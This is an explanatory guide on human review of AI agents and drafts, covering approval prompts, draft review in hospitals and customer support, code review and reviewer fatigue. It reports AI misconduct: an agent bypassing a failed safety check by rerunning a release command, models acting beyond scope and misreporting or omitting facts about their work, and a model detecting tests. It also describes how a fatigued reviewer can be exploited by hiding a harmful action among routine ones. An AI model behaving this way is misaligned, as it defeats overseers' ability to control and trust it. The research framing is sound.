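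A request also isn't honest if the agent won't accept "no". According to thezvi, the October Spec requires the model to support correction and shutdown and to raise any disagreement openly. It also forbids getting around a restriction indirectly or by delegating the forbidden step. Such a rule has to prevent behaviour like that in one incident from Anthropic's log, where a command to release new software failed a safety check and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check.

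After the classifier blocks an action, Claude is instructed to find a safer way and not to work around the block. A safer way can be hard to tell from a workaround. If the retailer's employee refuses a $70 refund because the customer's card has expired, offering a $70 voucher is helpful, but if she refuses because the customer has already had a replacement, the same voucher is a workaround. The assistant can't know which it is unless she gives her reason. As a further safeguard, after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user to step in, or ends the run if it has no way to ask.

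### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She said it also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. In some tests its account of its own actions was inaccurate. This makes the overstepping worse, because an employee who reads a false report won't know there is anything to reverse.

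Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing tasks, and Jain said balancing the two was difficult. A model that has learned to work past obstacles may also proceed when it lacks permission, but this is only a guess at the cause. OpenAI said it would investigate.

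Models also don't always stay within limits they have recognised. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that, in simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that a step was out of scope and took it anyway. Better instructions about scope wouldn't have prevented that.

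OpenAI caught the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before customers had the model, which counts in favour of its testing. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems, but only after cutting off their internet access. That restriction is enforced, so it holds regardless of how a model interprets its permissions.

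OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The report also found more signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. If a model is more careful to ask permission in tests than at work, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will handle a customer's money.

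A new model can therefore change how often the retailer's assistant asks, even if nobody at the retailer has changed a setting. After each update, the administrator could give the assistant a few vague requests in a trial account to see whether it asks. Large refunds and permanent deletions should require human approval regardless. The retailer can let the model decide whether to ask about the blue lamps, because refunding the wrong one would make the amount wrong by only $15.

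## Reviewing, editing and rejecting a finished draft

At an approval gate, an employee approves or rejects a single action. When the retailer's assistant drafts a reply to a customer, she can look up the order, rewrite a sentence or leave the draft for later, because nothing happens until she sends it. She also has more to judge than the amount and recipient of a proposed refund. A reply can have the right facts but the wrong tone, give a delivery date that nobody has confirmed, or fail to answer the customer's question.

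A draft also pulls its reader towards what it already says, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. An employee starting from a blank page has to work out what the customer needs, but one given a draft may only ask whether it is good enough. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues in which some primary care doctors received AI drafts of their replies to patients before others did. Doctors with drafts wrote significantly longer replies, took longer to read messages and saved no time replying. A longer reply isn't necessarily worse, but the drafts evidently changed what the doctors wrote.

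### Controls around a draft

The usual controls are accept, edit, regenerate and reject, but accepting a draft doesn't always send it immediately. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch hospital where doctors could start from the draft or from a blank reply but couldn't send the draft straight away. *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation* (Roller, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Charité hospital in Berlin that lets nurses send a suggested message unchanged, modify it or discard it. Sending directly is faster, while an edit box puts the text in front of the doctor but doesn't ensure that she reads it.

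Editing a draft keeps the parts the employee has already checked, whereas regenerating it replaces everything, so she has to start checking again. A new draft might warm up a cold opening but get the refund date wrong, even if the first draft had it right. Regenerating makes more sense when the assistant has misunderstood the complaint, provided she can tell it what to change, because otherwise it may repeat the mistake.

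A change-by-change comparison marks what the AI has inserted or deleted since an earlier version, and often lets the reviewer accept each change separately. If the AI changes two sentences in a forty-sentence warranty letter, the reviewer can go straight to them. But the comparison won't highlight an old address that the AI should have changed and didn't. It also doesn't help with a first draft, where all the text is new.

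Source links connect a statement to the record behind it. If a draft says "your parcel left on 3 October", the employee can open the link to the courier's record and check the date in seconds. Without opening it, she knows only that the assistant attached something, not whether it supports the statement.

Labels on AI text can inform colleagues, customers or both. Hu and colleagues report a survey experiment by Cavalier and colleagues, in which 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee judged replies to hypothetical patients. They preferred the AI-drafted replies to the doctors' own, but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was involved. They also preferred the shortest disclosure. A draft that an employee has mostly rewritten is harder to label, because "written by AI" would mislead the customer and leaving out the label might too. The software cannot confirm a label such as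 "checked by our staff", because it records only that someone pressed send.

Rejecting a draft improves later ones only if someone collects the rejections, works out what went wrong and changes the assistant's instructions. In one hospital pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians gave drafts a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After the developers revised the instructions, clinicians gave fewer thumbs-down ratings but used the drafts no more often. At the Dutch hospital, the developers finalized the instructions before the study began, and doctors couldn't see them.

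Rejections, like refused actions, are easier to act on when the employee gives a reason. A wrong amount means the system needs better data, and a gushing tone means it needs a different instruction. But if the employee rejected the draft because she had already phoned the customer, the draft may have had no fault. A short list of reasons beside the reject button would distinguish these cases, though it would add a click.

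### Doctors answering patients

Biro and colleagues ran a simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, to test whether doctors notice errors in AI drafts. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each doctor saw 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit the replies before "sending" them.

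Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists significant errors in four of the drafts. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the errors. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

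Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one doctor in five must have edited each faulty draft without fixing the error. An employer that treats "edited before sending" as proof of review would therefore count some drafts with missed errors as properly reviewed.

The study was small, and the patients were fictitious. All the doctors worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many would have overlooked the blood clot when writing unaided. The researchers put errors in 22% of the drafts. If errors are rarer in practice, reviewers may be less watchful. The next section covers this and other reasons reviewers miss errors.

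In daily work, clinicians have ignored most AI drafts. Hu and colleagues found that clinicians used 12% of drafts in one live pilot and 20% in another. In a third, use was 17.5% at first and 35.8% later, after nurses joined. But clinicians in that pilot sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found low use in live pilots and a near-universal need for edits.

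*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients between October 2023 and August 2024. Revised instructions had raised the share used from 12% to 20%. Turnaround was about 7% faster with drafts. But the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, so staff had more to read.

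The Dutch hospital's figure looks higher, with 100 doctors starting from the AI draft in 58% of the 919 replies they sent over 16 weeks in 2024. But by the researchers' main measure, only 43% of the replies that started from a draft, or a quarter of all replies, kept more than a tenth of its wording. By a second measure, the typical overlap in the rest of the replies that started from a draft was 58%, so it is unclear how much of those drafts the doctors discarded. Use varied by specialty, from 21% of replies in oncology to all 27 in orthopaedics, although every department had the same instructions.

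Drafts saved these doctors no time overall. When they kept a substantial part of the draft, they spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 when they started from a blank reply. But they took 53 seconds to start replying instead of 34, presumably because they had to read the draft as well as the message. The total was 153 seconds with a draft and 157 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

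These hospitals used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may write better drafts, but better wording may not be enough to save doctors time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations that compared AI-generated replies with the doctors' own. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing the AI's replies than writing their own. This conclusion comes from comparing texts, so it is weaker evidence about time than the Dutch hospital's logs.

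The Berlin nurses used far more of their suggestions. Between May 2024 and March 2026 the system produced 22,157 messages for kidney transplant patients, and the nurses sent 76% of them. It fills in templates that clinicians approved beforehand, so there is less to go wrong than in free text. Use varied greatly with the kind of message:

| Kind of message | Suggestions | Sent unchanged | Sent after editing | Not sent |
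|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | 4,949 | 90.4% | 7.5% | 2.2% |
| Reminder to send missing measurements | 14,240 | 77.6% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Warning about abnormal values | 2,968 | 16.3% | 4.1% | 79.6% |

When nurses edited the warnings, they often added facts missing from the system, such as an earlier phone call, and sometimes made the advice more urgent. The system worked from a copy of the records made at 4 a.m., so a suggestion could be out of date by the time a nurse saw it. These edits suggest that the nurses were using their judgement. A 98% acceptance rate is reassuring for appointment reminders but would be alarming for warnings about abnormal blood pressure. The retailer should likewise count acceptances separately for delivery updates and disputed refunds, because the overall rate would mostly reflect whichever message is more common.

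### Suggested replies in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) studied an AI assistant that suggested replies for customer-support staff. An earlier version of the paper was circulating in 2023, so the assistant is at least three years old and its results are a poor guide to the quality of current suggestions.

The 2023 version covered 5,179 support workers, according to the literature review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). Workers with the assistant were more productive, their customers' messages were more positive and fewer of them left their jobs. An analysis of the conversations suggested that the AI's recommendations led less-skilled workers to write more like highly skilled ones.

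Anchoring may have helped here. If a draft is better than what a new employee would have written, anchoring on it improves her reply, and she may learn from it. But anchoring is harmful when an experienced doctor who would have recognised a blood clot unaided accepts a draft that doesn't mention it. Whether to show the draft first therefore depends partly on who is reading it.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in which customer-service workers in the lowest-performing fifth followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time. The rate fell to 25% in the next fifth and about 18% in the top two fifths. The strongest workers may have known better answers, or they may have preferred their own wording. The adherence figures can't distinguish these explanations because they don't show whether the ignored suggestions were wrong.

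Even the weakest group ignored most suggestions, so managers shouldn't assume that staff with a drafting tool send whatever it writes. Managers also shouldn't set everyone the same target for accepting drafts, because at the retailer this would put the most pressure on the employees who currently reject the most, and they may be the best at recognising a bad reply.

### Code review under a doubling target

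Programmers have a well-established routine for reviewing output. One programmer submits a proposed change, called a *pull request*, and a colleague reads the altered lines, comments on them and approves the change before it is merged into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined how this routine held up at a mid-sized business-software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

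In April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. AI may not have caused the whole increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes (*reverts*) also fell slightly.

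The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, about half were approved by a person without comment. By the end, automated reviewers, which a later section discusses, covered 84% of pull requests.

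For every 100 pull requests before the target, about 39 received a human comment and 11 had no human review. By the end, there were about 310, of which roughly 65 received a human comment and 99 had no human review. People were commenting on more pull requests than before, but about nine times as many had no human review.

He and colleagues interpret the stable revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The rate is weaker evidence that the missing reviews were unnecessary. Someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change, and with fewer people reading the code, faults could stay hidden for longer. The revert rate also doesn't count faults that programmers fix in other ways, or code that works but is hard to maintain.

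Reviewers checked AI-written changes at least as closely as others. The company labelled these changes, so the researchers could compare changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, labelled changes were just as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. The fall in review therefore seems to come from the volume of work rather than from reviewers trusting the AI's code more. However, the researchers didn't know how the company applied the label, which weakens the comparison. By the end, the label was on about 90% of pull requests, so it could no longer help reviewers decide where to look first.

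This was an enthusiastic company with unlimited AI budgets, so other firms may not see the same changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate was typically lower for pull requests with traces of AI, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors may account for it.

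Open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, may review changes less strictly. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Among these, changes from people with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members, whereas for work done without AI, core members' changes were approved faster and with less scrutiny.

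### Contracts that make work easier to judge

A company that can't hire more reviewers can try to improve *reviewability*, which is how easily a competent person can judge whether a piece of AI work is acceptable. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) tested one way to do this, the *delegation contract*, which is a structured assignment for an AI agent. It states the objective, what is out of scope, the files the agent may change, the commands it may run and the actions it must not take. It also lists the expected tests, the acceptance criteria and the evidence the agent must return, such as the reason for each changed file and any known limitations.

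The experiment used ten small tasks in a program of about 600 lines, including bugs to fix and instructions to update. Two Claude models did each task both from an ordinary request, like one a competent colleague might write, and from a contract containing the same information. Four more runs used a contract with a fixed report template, bringing the total to 64. Three AI reviewers scored each result without being told which kind of assignment had produced it, giving 192 reviews.

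All 64 results passed hidden tests and no agent changed a file it shouldn't have, so the contracts had no room to improve the work itself. They did improve the evidence that came with it. The average score for that evidence rose from 3.90 to 4.73 out of 5, increasing in 22 of 30 matched pairs and falling in none. Agents listed their changed files with reasons in 93% of contract runs, compared with 7% of ordinary ones. They mentioned known limitations in 80% of contract runs but never after an ordinary request. All four agents added a section on remaining risks once the template required it, which none had done before.

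Contracts increased the agents' use of *tokens*, the units of text that models process, by 13%. The average run took 45 seconds instead of 33. Reports were more than twice as long, and the experiment didn't measure how long a person would take to read them. The weaker model's reports improved more, probably because the stronger one already wrote better reports unprompted.

The experiment's design accounts for part of the improvement, since the contract required evidence and the reviewers then scored how much evidence there was. The larger problem is that all the work was correct, so the experiment can't show whether reviewability helped people tell good work from bad, as it should. A tidy list of tests might reassure a reviewer just as much when the code is wrong.

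No person reviewed the results. The AI reviewers came from the same model family as the agents, as did the AI assistant that ran the experiment and drafted the paper. The best-supported finding is therefore only that these agents supplied evidence when asked and seldom otherwise. A manager can act on this with little effort by asking for a list of limitations in every assignment.

### A fluent report with something missing

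One agent in the experiment reported fixing four failing tests when there had been only two, and two of the three reviewers noticed. The reviewers had the code changes and test results as well as the agent's account, whereas readers of the retailer's Monday report usually have only the report.

Suppose 140 complaints arrived last week, but the assistant skipped 22 that consisted only of photographs. Its report is clear, every figure is correct for the 118 complaints it read, and every link opens the right message. The warehouse manager reads that late parcels are the main problem, although most of the photographs show broken plates.

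None of the usual controls reveals that the report omits some complaints. Editing can improve the wording, and regenerating will probably produce another report on the same 118 complaints. A comparison with the previous week shows fewer breakages, which looks like an improvement. The source links work, but they lead only to complaints the report includes.

The doctors in the simulation also faced omissions, but they could compare each draft with the patient's message. The warehouse manager could do the same only by reading all 140 complaints, which would defeat the purpose of the report. How well a person can review a text therefore depends on the material that comes with it as well as on the text itself. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines verification as checking files, records and logs in addition to the agent's answer.

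A contract for the Monday report could require the assistant to account for every complaint: 140 received, 118 included and 22 left out, with the reasons. The total of 140 should come from the customer-service system rather than the assistant. If the assistant mistook complaints sent as photographs for empty messages, it could honestly report 118 complaints and no known limitations, and only an independent count would reveal the missing 22.

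Even if the totals matched, the assistant might have misunderstood some complaints and, for example, filed the photographs under "other". The manager can check by picking ten complaints at random from the inbox and looking up how the report classified each one. With 22 of 140 missing or misfiled, he has about an 83% chance of finding at least one. He won't find any by following the report's links to the 118 complaints it covered properly.

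## Why reviewers miss errors, and what helps

The warehouse manager misses the photographs because the Monday report leaves them out. Reviewers also miss errors in material they are shown, as most of the doctors did with the four faulty drafts. An employer who wants reviewers to miss fewer errors has to know why they miss them, because a remedy for tired staff won't help staff who can't understand what they are approving.

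### One dangerous command

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports an experiment that measured how often people stop a dangerous action at a permission prompt. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no harm.

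The testers refused the command 143 times, a detection rate of 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Anthropic's coding agent, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

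Anthropic sells the product and published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files are at risk, though they may also have been less hurried. The figures also leave out mistaken refusals, so a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode stopped in this experiment.

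The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between testers. If the dangerous command appeared after a set time, the people who had already answered 50 prompts would be those who clicked fastest, and they may have been careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor decided when to show the command. Such differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%, but a retailer shouldn't expect either figure from its own staff or software.

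### Four ways to approve a mistake

Suppose the retailer's employee approves a $70 refund for a customer who has already accepted a replacement lamp. She may have done so out of *automation bias*, going along with the assistant's proposed refund although the customer's message is on her screen. This can happen with the first refund of the day.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, failed visibly, or contained a defect that the available checks didn't reveal. Participants readily recognised the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Misreading the evidence is consistent with automation bias, but a lack of skill could also explain it.

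With *approval fatigue*, reviewers check less carefully after many approvals. The employee would have noticed the replacement at nine in the morning, but by four she has approved 80 refunds and no longer opens the messages. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits this pattern. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people may keep approving out of habit or a need to keep moving, so an employer shouldn't take their approvals as a sign of growing trust in the agent.

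The employee may also lack the knowledge or information to judge the refund. If the prompt doesn't show the message about the replacement, she can read it carefully and still approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives an example from programming, a request to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. The paper analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 31 of these the prompt gave the user too little information, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval (some reports are in both groups).

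Reviewers may lack the expertise to catch errors even when they have complete information. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. Those doctors probably could not reliably pick out the system's mistakes, and they may also overrule it when it is correct.

Finally, skimming can be a reasonable choice. If the assistant wrongly issues 2% of $5 vouchers, the average loss is 10 cents per voucher, so a two-minute check that costs $1 isn't worth doing. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when little was at stake or the AI had done well before. Some did this deliberately, but one said the lapse might go unnoticed when they were very busy. A sensible habit can therefore carry over to a case that needs more care, such as a $500 refund in a queue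 of vouchers.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company thinks this suggests that many users approve prompts without reading them, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

An approval rate doesn't measure how well a reviewer catches errors. If 20 of the retailer's 1,000 refunds are wrong, a perfect reviewer refuses those 20 and approves 98%. A reviewer who refuses 20 refunds at random also approves 98%, but on average catches fewer than one of the wrong ones. To tell the two reviewers apart, the retailer needs to know which refunds were wrong.

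The same users refuse 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they are willing to say no. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, and refusing one may only mean "do it another way". The gap between 3% and 39% is therefore weak evidence that they should refuse more prompts. Their settings are better evidence of what they think of the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Rightly or wrongly, these users evidently didn't think the prompts were worth answering.

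In August and September 2026 Wu and colleagues asked their 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. 64% often did so for at least one kind. Careful code reviewers were not clearly different from the others (61% compared with 67%). Approving without close review was least common for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and most common for using the internet or connected tools (36%).

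Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did.

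This evidence is self-reported and correlational, so it can't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. Perhaps people who grant their agents more freedom also run into more incidents. Wu and colleagues also note that approving a familiar or low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, and they treat it as a habit rather than a mistake. Still, the survey gives employers little reason to expect that a talk about security incidents will make staff read their prompts.

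### Measured detection rates and the refund gate

The retailer's average loss is $4 per refund, and a careful review costs $1. Leaving aside mistaken refusals, the refund gate therefore saves money only if the reviewer stops more than 25% of the wrong refunds. The table applies this rule to the testers' rates and to the rate for the doctors who checked AI drafts.

| Reviewers | Detection rate | Loss prevented per refund | Net result after $1 for the review |
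|---|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.20 | −$0.80 |
| Testers overall | 13.6% | $0.54 | −$0.46 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | $0.68 | −$0.32 |
| Doctors checking drafts | 33% | $1.33 | +$0.33 |

Shop staff may be better or worse at judging refunds than programmers are at judging commands. But if the staff performed like the testers, the retailer would lose money on every review, even early in the day.

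The $1 pays for two minutes of careful work, but an employee who clicks "approve" after ten seconds costs only about 8 cents. If she stops 5% of the wrong refunds, she saves an average of 20 cents. The gate still pays for itself, but $3.80 of the $4 average loss remains. The greater danger is that her employer sees "approved by a person" in the records and drops a safeguard that works better, such as a daily limit on refunds.

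For permanent deletions, the reviewer had to stop more than 10% of mistakes for the approval step to be worth having. The same step could therefore be worthwhile in the morning, if the reviewer stops 17% of mistakes, but not in the afternoon if that rate falls to 5%.

This is why adding approval steps can weaken the existing ones. Suppose an employee reviews 40 large refunds a day, with an expected loss from errors of $4 each, and stops 17% of the wrong ones. She prevents $27.20 of losses a day. The retailer then adds 160 vouchers a day, each worth $10 and wrong 2% of the time. If the requests arrive in mixed order and her detection rate drops from 17% to 5% after the fiftieth request each day, she stops 8% of the wrong requests overall. She now prevents $12.80 of losses on refunds and $2.56 on vouchers, or $15.36 in total. The retailer pays for the extra time she spends reviewing five times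 as many requests, but she prevents only a little over half the losses she did before.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 coding actions and an automated filter that decided which ones a person should see. In one version, the simulated reviewer judged the first 25 requests perfectly, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request until reliability reached 20%. The share of dangerous actions that got through was lowest, at 42%, when the filter sent 64% of actions to the reviewer. When it sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through.

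An attacker could exploit such a reviewer by hiding one harmful action among routine ones. With 50 routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when the filter sent 88% of them for review, and never when it sent 26%.

As Turan acknowledges, these results follow from a fatigue curve that the simulation assumes, and no real people took part. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, so its accuracy can drop much more than that of Anthropic's testers, who stopped only 17% of the commands early on. The simulation shows how extra review can backfire, but an employer can't use it to choose the number of prompts.

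### Fewer and riskier prompts

The obvious way to reduce fatigue is to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Code showed users 84% fewer prompts when it ran commands in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area where they can't reach the rest of the computer. This figure doesn't show whether users paid more attention to the remaining prompts.

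*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came closer to testing that. In the study, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided whether to allow each action. For another group, an AI model allowed eight actions that the task required and left the other ten, including all seven that overstepped, to the participant.

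The group with 18 prompts blocked 59.6% of the oversteps, and the group with ten blocked 53.9%. Yan didn't formally compare the two, but there is no sign that fewer, riskier prompts made people more alert. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this is a weak test of fatigue in employees who answer hundreds.

Participants in a third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private data. This cut the average number of prompts to 10.9. But the group blocked only 39.6% of the oversteps, after adjustment about 20 percentage points less than the group that decided on everything. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. They felt as much in control as the other groups.

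Yan can't say why people with their own rules approved more. Choosing "ask" postponed the decision and gave no protection unless the participant later said no. Every attempt to read private data that day was an overstep, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. The administrator at the retailer should likewise settle what she can in advance. If the assistant never needs to read staff messages, she should forbid it to do so rather than have employees decide each time.

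### Showing what will change

Reviewers who lack information need a better screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four screens on 80 unpaid volunteers. In one scenario, a user says that an auditor may receive summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv, which it has filled with the full invoice records. The recipient and file name look fine, and the problem is visible only in the earlier steps.

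Each volunteer used one screen to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
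| The same facts, arranged around a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The volunteers approved fewer forbidden requests with each richer screen. With exact details alone, they still approved more than two in five, which is a concern for products whose prompts show only the pending command. The last improvement is uncertain. After adjustment, the screen with the combined statement reduced wrong approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, the combined statement didn't help, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each of the last two screens.

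Better detection came with more mistaken refusals, which matter a great deal when most requests are good. Moving from the first screen to the last raised detection from 45% to 76%. In the refund example, this would prevent another $1.23 of losses per refund, for 14 cents of extra reading time. But refusals of legitimate requests rose by almost six percentage points. If each one costs the retailer $30, that adds about $1.70 per refund, and the last screen loses money compared with the first. Each group had only 20 volunteers, so the rise in refusals could be due to chance. The volunteers may also have been more suspicious than shop staff would be, because half the requests they saw were bad. A retailer that changes its approval screen should still count both the good refunds that staff refuse and the bad ones they stop.

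Wu and colleagues' survey offers some support from everyday work. Developers who inspected an agent's changes in a line-by-line comparison said they less often approved four kinds of action without close review: reading sensitive files, accessing protected data, altering live systems or their settings, and running destructive commands. Careful developers may be more likely to use the comparison in the first place, so the survey can't show that it made them more careful. Hossain and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of cause, but its volunteers judged invented requests. A workplace trial would be needed to show whether employees keep reading the extra detail after the first few weeks.

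Adding the AI's reasons for its proposal is riskier. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations increased overreliance unless they made the answer easier to check. An employee who reads "The customer has had a poor experience, so a refund is appropriate" has to trust the assistant's judgement, but she can verify "Promised for 3 October, delivered on 9 October" in seconds if it comes with a link to the courier's record. Even then, she may feel surer than she should. Hossain and colleagues also mention an interface, tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, that helped people find errors in an agent's record faster but made them more confident when they were wrong.

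### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

To reduce automation bias, the software can have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. At the retailer, the employee would read the complaint and enter the amount she would refund before the software showed her the assistant's $70. If she had entered zero because the customer accepted a replacement, the disagreement would be hard to overlook.

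The idea comes from 2021 work by Buçinca and colleagues on *cognitive forcing functions*, design features that make people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion. As *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) recounts, these features reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

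In a later test by Ghosh and colleagues, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before giving their verdict, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group answered no questions. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors.

People who answered questions about assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who answered "what if" questions. According to the abstract, this shows that the assumption questions reduced overreliance. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, which answered no questions, so the "what if" questions may instead have increased overreliance. After adjustment, the assumption group was less accurate than the control group, although its raw accuracy was higher. Participants considered the "what if" questions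 more helpful, so an employer shouldn't choose between such designs by asking staff which they prefer.

This experiment doesn't test the retailer's version, because participants had already seen the AI's work when they answered the questions. It also wasn't part of anyone's job. If an employee has to work out every refund herself first, the assistant saves her little time, so committing first makes more sense for a few large refunds or a random sample than for the whole queue.

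### Time limits and planted errors

An employer could limit how long anyone reviews without a break. The lower detection rate after 50 prompts in Anthropic's experiment is a reason to try this, but Anthropic doesn't report testing whether a break restores attention. Alternatively, the software could lock the "approve" button for a few seconds. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that extra time isn't enough by itself, since volunteers with the log took longer than those with the combined statement and approved more forbidden requests. Neither study tested a lock or a limit, so the case for them rests on inference.

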